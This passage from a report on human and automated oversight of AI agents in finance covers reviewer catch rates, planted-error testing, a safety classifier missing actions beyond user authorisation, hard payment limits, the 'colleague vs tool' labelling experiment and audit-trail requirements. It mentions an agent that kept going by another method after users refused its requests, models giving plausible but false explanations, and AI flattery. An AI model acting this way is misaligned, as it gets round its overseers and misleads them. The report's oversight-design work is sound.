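Hsu and colleagues suggest checking whether the screen names the specific record an action will change, in addition to the reviewing times, edits and refusals that distinguish T2 from T3. All of these measures need careful interpretation.

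Response time can be a misleading measure of how carefully a reviewer checks. The median response time of Yu and colleagues' reviewers rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half, even though they commented less. Most likely, proposals waited longer in a queue. A finance department should instead record how long the invoice was open on the reviewer's screen and whether the reviewer opened the delivery record.

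The rejection rate depends partly on how accurate the agent is, so a low rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Claude Code's users approve 97% of single requests, and a perfect reviewer of the manufacturer's agent would approve 98.55% of its invoices. A better measure is the share of errors that reviewers catch, with the total number of errors estimated from an independent sample. If the agent makes 145 errors a month and reviewers rightly reject or correct 29 invoices, they catch 20%.

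Firms often measure something other than whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. In its first month in production, the share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61% to over 89%, and the three analysts said its written explanations saved them effort. Neither result shows whether the analysts would notice a wrong explanation.

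### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm can run the planted-error test that Hsu and colleagues propose by taking real invoices, changing an amount or a bank account, and putting them in the approval queue as if the agent had prepared them. The software uses a hidden mark to block each one, even if the reviewer approves it. The firm should also plant some correct invoices that look odd, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch 100% of the errors.

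Suppose the manufacturer's reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. If the agent makes 30 real errors in the same period and reviewers catch them at the same rate, about 9 get through, though the interval means it could be from 6 to 13. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side, the firm would need roughly 320 planted errors.

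An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. Reviewers who found all 25 wrong amounts but only 10 of 25 changed bank accounts would also score 70%, even though the 15 changes they missed would send money to thieves.

#### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI models as reviewers of computer chip designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. One likely reason is that a planted bug changes a single visible detail, whereas a real one sits in model-written code that looks right. Similarly, an agent that links an invoice to the wrong delivery will produce a plausible explanation for the match, while an invoice with one altered digit may contradict the rest of the file.

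A firm testing its reviewers can also easily forget to test for missing items. If it only alters figures, it won't learn whether reviewers notice a missing invoice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in scientific papers, and every AI system it tested had trouble catching omissions.

How often planted errors appear also matters. Lijo notes that his tests can't show the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. If the manufacturer planted all 50 errors in one day's 480 invoices, more than one invoice in ten would be wrong, and reviewers might become unusually alert. Spreading the errors over several months would be better.

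Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. A tester may choose only subtle changes, while many real mistakes are obvious. A planted fraud also usually lacks the clues that may accompany a real one, such as a strange email or a complaint from the true supplier. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) partly addresses this by planting subtle, clear and blatant errors of each type, a few per document. A finance department could also reuse mistakes its agent really made, with the supporting documents as they were at the time.

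### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

The simplest response to these problems is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The first reviewer can read each request, while the second is likely to approve a harmful one among the routine ones. Claude Code's users seem to give more thought to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

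In the earlier example, the manufacturer's agent could escalate 2,000 of the 10,000 invoices, and these would contain 130 of its 145 errors. Reviewers who catch 70% of those would stop 91 errors. Reviewers who checked all 10,000 invoices would have to catch 63% of the errors to stop as many, and at two minutes an invoice the work would take 333 hours instead of 67. Errors would also make up 6.5% of what the reviewers saw instead of 1.45%, which should make them easier to notice. The other 15 errors would never reach a reviewer, so the company would still need random checks.

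*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones and sending only the rest to people, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. Reviewers shouldn't decide case by case which actions need their approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

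A company could go further and stop having people and agents work on the same cases. In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and used them badly. They conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI system, and rarely to a person assisted by it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in a fact-checking experiment also put in less effort after seeing a confident prediction. Under this approach, the manufacturer would let the agent finish routine invoices and give a clerk the unusual ones without the agent's answer. That might not suit invoices, because the agent's search for a missing delivery saves the clerk work.

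### A second independent check

Software can review every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that the automated check allowed. Adding human review after the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of the 116 that the automated check missed, so the two checks weren't independent.

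The software catches a smaller share of errors in real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

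A stricter reviewer catches more errors but also blocks more good work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested eight models as reviewers of AI-written scientific code. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. The models that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most changes. In accounts payable, a clerk would have to review each wrongly rejected invoice.

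AI reviewers also need to know the rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted errors in software for calculations such as tax and insurance premiums. The calculations were wrong only under conventions of the field that the code didn't state, and detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one case, the model raised an irrelevant concern in all five runs and then declared the calculation correct. A company that wants an AI model to check its agent's accruals should therefore give the model its written accounting policy.

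An AI reviewer can also trust another agent too much. Lijo had one model check briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer an error rate for the drafter that was a tenth of the true rate, it looked up seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate, it passed no wrong figures. The reviewer should receive only the proposed action and the source documents, without the first agent's reputation or reasoning.

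### Making reviewers engage

Approval is harder to give by habit when reviewers have to decide before seeing the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this method, called cognitive forcing, reduces over-reliance. For example, a reviewer could type in the supplier's account number from the company's own records before the screen shows the one the agent proposes. Doing this for every invoice would use up the time the agent saves, so it makes sense mainly for changed bank details and large payments. Hsu and colleagues likewise suggest tying forced engagement to specific hazards and regulatory triggers.

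Clearer approval screens may help at less cost. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. Some users had turned approval off to avoid hundreds of requests, and others couldn't tell from the request what the action would do. A treasurer asked to "Approve batch 14" couldn't tell either, but might stop if the request were to "Pay $30,000 to an account added yesterday".

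Refusing should also be as easy as approving. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A form that takes one click to approve but a written reason to refuse pushes people towards approval.

Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence for them is limited. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't, but the two groups' estimates of how often the system was wrong didn't differ significantly. Seeing errors may work better than being warned about them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw AI-generated diagrams with error rates of 10%,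 30% or 50%, and those who saw more errors used the system less. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed might therefore reduce overtrust, though it could also make them reject good work.

### Hard limits in place of approval

A company can also use software limits in place of approval. In programming, a sandbox is a closed-off area that keeps an agent away from anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. The manufacturer could let its agent pay without approval only when the invoice matches an order and a delivery, the amount is below $1,000 and the supplier's bank details haven't changed for 90 days. It could also cap these payments at $20,000 a day.

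Suppose a forged email persuades the agent that a supplier owed $30,000 has changed banks. If a person approves each payment but catches only 30% of such errors, the forger has a 70% chance of getting the money. If the agent instead acts alone within the limits, the payment system refuses the payment because both the amount and the new account break the rules. A careless approver could also release a whole day's batch, which averages nearly $2 million, while the agent acting alone can send at most $20,000 a day. This is why Hsu and colleagues think a tightly bounded T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent with an inattentive supervisor.

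Limits such as a cap in the payment system apply whatever method the agent uses, while refusing a request on screen stops only that attempt. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by a different method.

The limits have to be right, however, and the agent must not be able to change them. They stop only the errors somebody anticipated. A duplicate $800 invoice from a genuine supplier could pass if the agent linked it to another delivery on the same order. If every payment under the cap were wrong, the manufacturer could still lose about $420,000 in a month of 21 working days, so it would need to check samples of the payments and supplier statements soon after paying. It still needs an attentive treasurer for the large and unusual payments outside the limits, because a treasurer who phones suppliers may notice a fraud that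 no rule describes. The treasurer would now have far fewer requests to read.

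## Does it matter whether an agent is called a colleague or a tool?

In the most direct experiment on this question, managers caught about 41% of the errors in a set of documents, whether the researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. The label seemed to matter only to managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. They reviewed the documents less accurately when the supposed author was an AI employee. That subgroup was small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The practices that often come with the employee label, such as restricted access and a named supervisor, are easier to justify than the label itself.

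### The case for the colleague framing

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. (This is Megan Hsu of the consulting firm BCG, not the Mike Hsu behind the Agent Reliability Profile.) Of these, 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or on a "work chart", which shows people and AI systems together. These companies were more likely to be large and to be in technology or financial services.

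The researchers describe a fictional accounts-payable agent of this kind, called Heath Ledger. It has a job title, a job description and a monthly performance review, and staff deal with it through a shared inbox or chat. Heath Ledger matches each invoice to an order and writes a short memo recommending that a manager approve, reject or hold it. It can ask for missing documents or schedule an invoice for the next payment run, but only a human manager can release the payment.

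Supporters of calling agents colleagues argue that companies already know how to control people whose work they can't watch all day. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends giving agents, like employees, defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. CUInsight's *Welcome the AI agents*, written for credit unions, applies the same idea to access. A teller can't approve their own override, so an agent shouldn't be able to either. BNY's "digital employees", which have their own logins, fit this model. MIT Sloan's *How organizations can capture value from digital colleagues* argues more broadly that companies need to manage AI as part of their teams and processes, not only as individual tools.

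Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, writing for BCG's research institute, say some leaders also hope the label itself will help, assuming that a human-like AI system will feel less foreign to workers or show investors and customers that the company is ambitious. In a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, cited by Fortune (2026), 76% of executives saw agentic AI as more of a coworker than a tool.

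### The case for the tool framing

People who prefer "tool" want users to keep seeing the work as their own and therefore check it. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles gives the example of someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet. They would normally think "I made a mistake", but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may start to think that Steve made it. A manager may also check an agent's work less if it is called an employee, assuming that the company wouldn't have assigned them a bad one.

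An agent can't take over responsibility the way an employee can. Matthew Kropp of BCG, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2026) that nobody can hire or fire an AI system, so a person has to be responsible for the process. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the mismatch that arises when people hold the agent responsible although only people can face the consequences. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes a company with an agent named Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made a mistake. If Kevin had linked an invoice to the wrong delivery, it would be more useful to ask which records the agent could see and who approved the match.

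An agent that talks like a person may cause problems even if it has no job title. In FStech's *Finance AI is about honesty, not personality*, a content designer at the expense-software company Pleo argues that charm and fluency can hide poor work, and cites Stanford research in which AI systems affirmed people about 50% more than humans did. A finance director who asks whether cash will last twelve months needs an accurate answer, even if it is unwelcome. Pleo is building five agents of its own, so the argument is about how agents present themselves, not how much they may do.

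The label can also upset staff. When the HR software company Lattice announced in July 2024 that it would give AI workers official employee records, the public reaction was fierce, according to Every. One manager told Wiles's team that putting AI on the organisation chart is a good way to make people feel easily replaceable.

The argument about authorship is strongest when a person asks for each piece of work. A clerk who asks for a draft email and sends it under their own name is plainly responsible for it. But if the manufacturer's agent takes 480 invoices a day from an inbox and posts them, no clerk will feel like their author, even if everyone calls the agent a tool. In that case, the company has to assign responsibility explicitly.

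### How the experiment worked

Wiles and colleagues invited the surveyed managers to a second session about a week later, and 857 completed it. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. The draft dates the work to January 2025, but the year is almost certainly a misprint. The trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates the experiment to January 9–16, 2026 and the university's ethics approval to December 2025.

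Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three introductions:

- **AI tool.** The manager had used a generative AI tool, which they had recently started using, to draft the documents.
- **AI employee.** "ALEX-3", an AI system, had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the organisation chart.
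- **Human employee.** "Alex", a recent hire, had drafted them. Alex had also been a direct report for six months and appeared on the chart.

The main measure was an F-score:

*F-score = 2 × real errors flagged / (all items flagged + all real errors)*

If a document set has 17 errors and a manager flags ten items, seven of them real errors, the score is 14/27, or about 0.52, which is close to the average manager's score.

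The researchers also asked managers whether they wanted somebody else to review the documents. Nearly everyone said yes when asking carried no penalty, so a second version of the question tied the answer to the study's reward scheme. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their leadership and others.

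### What the label changed

Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The results differed for managers at companies with AI agents on their org chart.

| Outcome | All managers, tool label | Change with AI-employee label | Agents on chart, tool label | Change with AI-employee label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score | 0.48 | almost none | 0.44 | down 7 points |
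| Errors caught | 41% | almost none | 37% | down 7 points |
| Asked for another review, with stakes | 46% | up 3 points | 50% | up 22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 59% | down 2 points | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | up 3 points | 19% | up 8 points |

These managers treated the AI employee differently from a human one. Compared with the tool label, their estimated review score was about 5 points higher with the human label and about 7 points lower with the AI-employee label. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, O’Donnell (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that AI employees are "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates".

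In the full sample, scores under the human and tool labels were practically identical. Krass and HCAMag overstate the results in their summaries when they say managers were most careful with human work.

The AI-employee label didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI either, which counts against one of the main arguments for using it. But about 90% of those given the tool label already wanted to adopt AI tools, so there was little room for an increase. The AI-employee label raised the share who felt comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to about 69%. It had no clear effect on worries about job security. Kropp and colleagues report that the framing also erodes professional identity and trust, but the March draft supports this only with correlations. Managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate tended to trust the company's AI plans less, but also to be more optimistic about AI.

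### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness is the small size of the subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with agents on the org chart, there were only about 187 of them, or 62 per label. The label's effect on the review score differed by 8.4 points between these managers and the others, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. The difference was 25 points (8 to 42) for requests for another review and about 10 points for responsibility assigned to oneself, where the interval just includes zero. The draft's graphs show 90% intervals, which are narrower and make the results look more certain.

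The researchers registered the trial before the experiment, but the registry doesn't make the analysis plan public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers had planned to examine this subgroup. They did ask about organisation charts before the experiment, so the labels can't have affected those answers.

Companies also weren't randomly assigned to put agents on their charts, so those that did may differ in other ways. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they split managers by daily AI use, technology industry or company size. They don't report the same check for seniority, although 43% of respondents at companies with agents on the chart were in the lowest of three management ranks, compared with 30% elsewhere. The draft's comparison with the human label adds little reassurance, because it rearranges the same regression and produces the same estimates for the subgroup.

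Even if the effect is real, the experiment can't show that the word "employee" caused it. ALEX-3 also had a name, six months on the team and a place in the reporting line, while the tool was new. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an assistant with six months' experience. In the introductions, the manager had also "used" the tool to draft the documents, whereas ALEX-3 had written them itself. Removing the name alone might therefore change very little.

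The task was a poor match for accounts payable in some respects. Managers didn't know the company, couldn't look anything up in a ledger and had about four minutes per document if they attempted all five. They also faced no real loss if an error got through. A controller checking a real payment to a known supplier might behave differently, whatever the agent is called.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and three of its four authors work at BCG, which advises companies on adopting AI. BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the effect was limited to a subgroup. The draft's figure is 16%, but it refers to the F-score. The share of errors caught fell from 37% to 30%, or by about 19%, which may explain most of the difference between the two figures. HCAMag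 describes a July 2026 version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, that still reports 16% and finds the effect mainly at companies with agents on the chart.

#### Passing the work on

Wiles interprets the additional requests for review as managers passing the job to somebody else. Her draft also supports a more favourable explanation. At companies with agents on the org chart, the AI-employee label made managers' decisions about further review match their performance about 17 points more often. They did worse than under the tool label and were more likely to ask for help. Since managers at these companies caught only 37% of errors even under the tool label, asking was usually the right decision.

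The extra reviews could make up for the weaker first check. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one misses. Under the tool label, the first reviewer catches 37% of errors and asks for a second review half the time, so together they catch about 49%. Under the AI-employee label, the first reviewer catches 30% but asks for a second review 72% of the time, so the total is again about 49%. The company would pay for 44% more second reviews to get the same result.

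But the second reviewer works at the same company and may see the same label. If they also catch only 30%, the total falls to 45%. It would fall further if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors, or if the second assumed the first had checked properly.

### Other studies of human-like machines

Older experiments suggest that human-like features can affect trust, although they don't test job titles. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley found that people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice than when it drove the same way without them. The participants also blamed the car less after a crash that another driver had caused. In Wiles's study, by contrast, the human-like label increased the AI system's share of responsibility. But the managers in that study were dividing responsibility between themselves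 and the system, whereas the crash was clearly a third party's fault.

In *Almost Human* (2016), De Visser and colleagues gave participants advice that gradually became less reliable. Participants' trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like. If accountants react the same way, a team used to an agent called "Alex" may be slower to notice when a model update makes the agent worse.

But dropping the human name wouldn't remove overtrust. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment deferred more to a harsh mark when they knew it came from software.

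None of these experiments compared calling the same working AI agent an "employee" with calling it a "tool" in a finance department. *AI as an Employee* (2024), a separate trial from Peking University, would not fill that gap because it concerns how managers evaluate creative work.

### Keeping the practices without the label

A company can give an agent a supervisor and restricted access without giving it a human name. Many companies already use both the colleague and tool framings. In the survey, 76% of managers at companies with agents on the org chart said their company also presents AI as a tool. Practices borrowed from managing people need some changes to work for agents.

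| Practice | What carries over | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Grant only what the job requires | Software must enforce the limits, because an agent may not follow written instructions |
| Segregation of duties | Different parties prepare and approve | Two agents with the same model may make the same mistake |
| Named supervisor | One person answers for the work | The supervisor needs samples and alerts, because the agent works too fast to watch |
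| Performance review | Compare results with a standard | Start a new record when the model changes |
| Discipline | Withdraw authority after serious errors | Suspension limits the damage, but the threat of it won't make the agent careful |

A human name may mislead most in performance reviews, because it suggests that the agent stays the same from one review to the next, as a human clerk would. An agent called ALEX-3 may be running on a different model by June, but staff will still remember its good results from January. Showing the model version and last test date beside the agent's name would make the change visible.

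An agent's supervision also needs to be defined more precisely than a person's. The National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* advises employers to decide who will supervise an agent and how. For the manufacturer, the accounts-payable manager might check 250 randomly chosen postings a month, approve every change to a supplier's bank details and have the power to suspend the agent. Adding the agent to an organisation chart would not settle these details. Wiles and colleagues recommend a responsible human owner for each agent and minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions. They say further review should supplement careful checking.

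One person can supervise only a limited number of agents. In Clark (2026), *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, the workplace adviser Brian Elliott says he has learned to run no more than two or three at once. Clark also points out that agents can fail silently, whereas a struggling employee may ask for help or fall behind, which a supervisor can notice.

Treating agents as staff may affect managers' incentives too. Clark reports that companies are asking how to pay managers whose human staff are replaced by agents, since pay and seniority often depend on headcount. If agents count towards headcount, managers have a reason to add more and not to suspend those that perform badly. Paying managers for the accuracy of the process would avoid this.

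The label matters outside the company too. The National Law Review warns that an agent's emails, sent from a company address with a corporate signature, may be impossible to tell from a person's. If "Alex in Accounts Payable" confirms a supplier's new bank details, the supplier may reasonably assume a person has checked them. A signature that identifies the sender as an automated system and names a human contact would prevent that misunderstanding.

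A company could test the label's effect by planting errors in the approval queue and randomly varying the agent's name on the screen. If reviewers normally catch 70% of errors, detecting a fall to 63% with reasonable confidence would take about 700 planted errors per label, or 1,400 in total. At 50 a month, the manufacturer would need more than two years. It would be simpler to call the system "invoice-matching agent" and show its human owner's name beside it. This costs almost nothing, and no one has yet demonstrated a benefit in finance work from calling an agent a colleague.

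## What do auditors and regulators look for?

Most of the binding rules that apply to AI agents in back-office finance were written before the agents existed. A listed company has to show that its financial controls work, and a bank has to obey the laws on payments and money laundering, whether a clerk or an agent does the work. Documents specifically about generative AI and agents are mostly guidance, which a firm can depart from without breaking the law. Auditors and bank examiners want similar evidence from listed companies and banks, showing what the agent had permission to do and whether anyone would have noticed if it had done something else.

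### What US law asks of a financial control

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, the management of a company listed in the United States must assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and publish its conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires management to keep evidence for its assessment and to use a recognised framework. Most companies use the 2013 framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives.

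A separate provision of US securities law requires listed companies to carry out transactions as management has authorised, either case by case or through general rules. An agent that posts invoices under a written limit follows a general rule. If nobody has written the limit down, it is hard to show that management authorised the posting.

Auditors of listed companies must follow Auditing Standard 2201 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees them. The standard requires them to test a control's design (whether it would prevent or detect a material error if it worked as intended) and its operation (whether it did work that way). When testing operation, the auditor also considers whether the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do it. The standard has no equivalent wording for an agent. The nearest substitutes are probably the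 agent's permissions, for authority, and test results for the version in use, for competence.

Auditors grade a faulty control by the error it could let through, which may be much larger than any error they have found. The most serious grade is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A company with one material weakness can't call its controls effective.

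Suppose the manufacturer is listed in the US and its agent has recorded $120,000 of maintenance as equipment. That is far below the $2.5 million starting point for materiality. But if the agent decides how to record all $6 million of the year's maintenance bills, misreading the policy could misstate profit by more than twice that threshold. The auditor would then look for another control that limits the damage. If the controller compares additions to equipment with the budget each month and investigates any difference above $100,000, errors of up to $100,000 a month, or about $1.2 million a year, could still go undetected. That is below $2.5 million, so the agent's weakness might not be material, provided the controller actually does the comparison.

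### What changes when an agent does the work

The auditor's tests depend on whether the company relies on the agent as a control or only uses it to prepare work. If the agent drafts a reconciliation and an accountant checks it against the bank statement, the accountant's check is the control, so the auditor will test that check and the accuracy of the reports the accountant used. If the company relies on the agent to prevent wrong postings by matching orders, deliveries and invoices, the auditor has to test the agent. A company can make its audit easier by keeping its most important controls outside the agent, for example by having ordinary software compare the ledger with every large supplier's statement.

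An AI agent is awkward to test because it fits neither of the usual methods. For a manual control that operates many times a day, audit firms commonly test 25 or more cases. For an automated control, they may test only one case of each kind, because software that follows fixed rules handles every case of that kind the same way. Standard 2201 lets auditors rely partly on an earlier year's test if the program hasn't changed and the company controls access and changes properly. An agent built on a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one test shows little about how it will handle later cases.

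Treating the agent like a clerk and testing a sample of its postings isn't much better. By the formula for clean samples, the error rate could still be as high as 11% after 25 correct postings, or about 5% after 60. A year of the manufacturer's monthly samples would be stronger evidence, if the model hasn't changed. The standard allows auditors to use work by internal auditors and others who are competent and objective, so an accounts-payable manager who wants to keep the agent running would be a poor choice to do the sampling.

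Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) lists four assumptions behind existing controls: a human owns each judgement, systems behave deterministically, roles can enforce segregation of duties, and changes are made in managed releases. Uniqus is a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, but each assumption is hard to sustain in the manufacturer's accounts-payable department.

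An auditor can ask a clerk why they treated a repair as an expense, but if an agent made the decision, the manager responsible for the process may not even have seen it. The company therefore needs a written policy precise enough for someone else to judge whether the agent applied it correctly.

Auditors also often test a control by repeating it on the same documents. A second run of the agent may produce a different match if the system isn't deterministic, and even the same match may only repeat the original mistake. A better test is for the auditor to compare the order, the delivery record and the invoice without the agent.

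Agents' roles can fail to separate duties even when the permissions on every login look correct. The manufacturer might let one agent post invoices and another prepare payments, and both would pass an access review. But if the first agent can instruct the second, together they can turn a forged invoice into a payment. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) lists segregation of duties among the new risks of such workflows, along with cascading errors, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. Uniqus therefore wants companies to examine what the full workflow can do.

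Changes to an agent are hard to control because people can alter its behaviour without a software release. Suppose somebody adds a line to its instructions in October telling it to treat repairs above $5,000 as equipment. An auditor who tested the agent in June would have no evidence of how it behaved in November. The auditor would need a record of the edit to know about the change, and would then have to test the periods before and after it separately.

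### What COSO and the PCAOB have said

COSO published guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, keeps the 17 principles of COSO's 2013 framework and applies them to eight types of AI capability. Two of these types cover most of the work in accounts payable and the monthly close. One is automated transaction processing and reconciliation. The other is the coordination of multi-step tasks. COSO's example of this is an agent that pulls balances, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up work and compiles a package for review.

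COSO's central advice is to treat generative AI output as a claim that needs validation. It also wants each tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it, and a written record of who is responsible for settings such as the tool's instructions and the data sources it searches. COSO says these should be managed as carefully as other controlled system settings. A company that followed this advice would know who made the October edit, and someone would have had to approve it.

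The guidance leaves out ordinary IT controls, such as network security and segregation of duties inside accounting systems, because COSO has covered them elsewhere, but COSO still considers them necessary. A company that used only the new document would miss some of its best protection against an agent, including a read-only login that stops the agent from editing purchase orders.

COSO also suggests using several independent models to check one another. Different models can make the same mistake, so their agreement alone shouldn't count as validation.

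*COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026), an article in the magazine of the Institute of Internal Auditors, presents COSO's guidance as a way to align AI governance with control frameworks that organisations already use. The guidance is not law, but because so many companies base their legally required assessment on COSO's framework, an auditor may well ask a company that ignores the guidance how else it meets the same principles.

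The PCAOB has said more publicly about auditors' own use of AI than about their clients' agents. These statements were speeches and requests for comment, which don't change what an auditor must do. George Botic, then its acting chair, said in December 2025 that AI could improve audits but might also erode auditors' scepticism and professional judgement, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE*. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting* (2026) describes the board's 2026 request for comments on its priorities, including how it should use AI itself. Dozens of respondents wanted AI and private-equity ownership of accounting firms to be top priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

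A recent change to the PCAOB's binding standards affects agents, although the board didn't write it for them. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, auditors must evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to them. They have to understand how the company received and processed the information, and test either the information itself or the controls over it. For example, if an agent copies the amount from a supplier's PDF invoice into the accounting system, the auditor needs to know whether the figure in the system matches the invoice.

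Accounting firms are adding more detailed advice. Crowe's *AI for ICFR* recommends that a person review AI output before use if it could affect estimates, disclosures or other high-risk areas. For structured, lower-risk work, it accepts a review of exceptions. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests starting an IT audit by finding out where the company uses AI, which systems and suppliers are involved, and how the company governs them.

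### What an audit trail must hold

A good test of an audit trail is to pick one entry and try to explain it months later. One example is the $4,000 invoice for 100 pump parts. On June 12, the manufacturer's agent found the missing 40 parts under a mistyped order number, linked them to the order and posted the invoice. CPA Practice Advisor's *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* advises buyers to ask every vendor what records an agent leaves when it reconciles an account. In National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig recommends that banks keep inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. The table applies that list to the June 12 entry and adds the agent's authority and the entry itself.

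| Record | For this entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The entry | $4,000 added to stock and to the debt to the supplier, with the time and the agent's own login | Whether the agent, and not a person using its login, made the posting |
| Inputs and sources | Copies of the invoice, the order and both delivery records as they stood on June 12 | Whether the evidence supported the match |
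| Tool calls | Each search and its result, the posting, and any attempt that the system rejected | Whether the agent looked in the right places and stayed within its permissions |
| Version and settings | The model version, instructions, confidence threshold and connected data sources | Whether this was the configuration the company had tested |
| Authority | The rule allowing it to post matched invoices up to $5,000, and the name of its owner | Whether management had authorised the posting |
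| Checks and approvals | The result of each automatic check, and what any approver saw and decided | Whether the control operated |
| Later changes | Any correction or reversal, with a reason and a name | Whether somebody altered the entry afterwards, and why |

Copies of the sources matter because the originals change. If the warehouse corrects the mistyped order number on June 15, an auditor who looks it up in January will find two ordinary deliveries and no apparent reason for the agent's search. The auditor won't be able to tell whether the agent had good reason to link the second delivery or guessed.

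An auditor reviewing a June decision in January can't rely on running the agent again. The vendor may have withdrawn the model by then, and even the same version may take different steps. The auditor has to replay the decision by going through the stored inputs and tool results in order.

The agent's own explanation needs particular caution. A note such as "matched to second delivery, order number mistyped" can help an auditor find the evidence, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for a match that it made on some other basis. The tool log is better evidence because it shows whether the agent opened the delivery record.

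The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log. The company should check that every ledger entry under the agent's login has a log record, and that every posting in the log appears in the ledger. Neither check works if the agent shares a login with a clerk.

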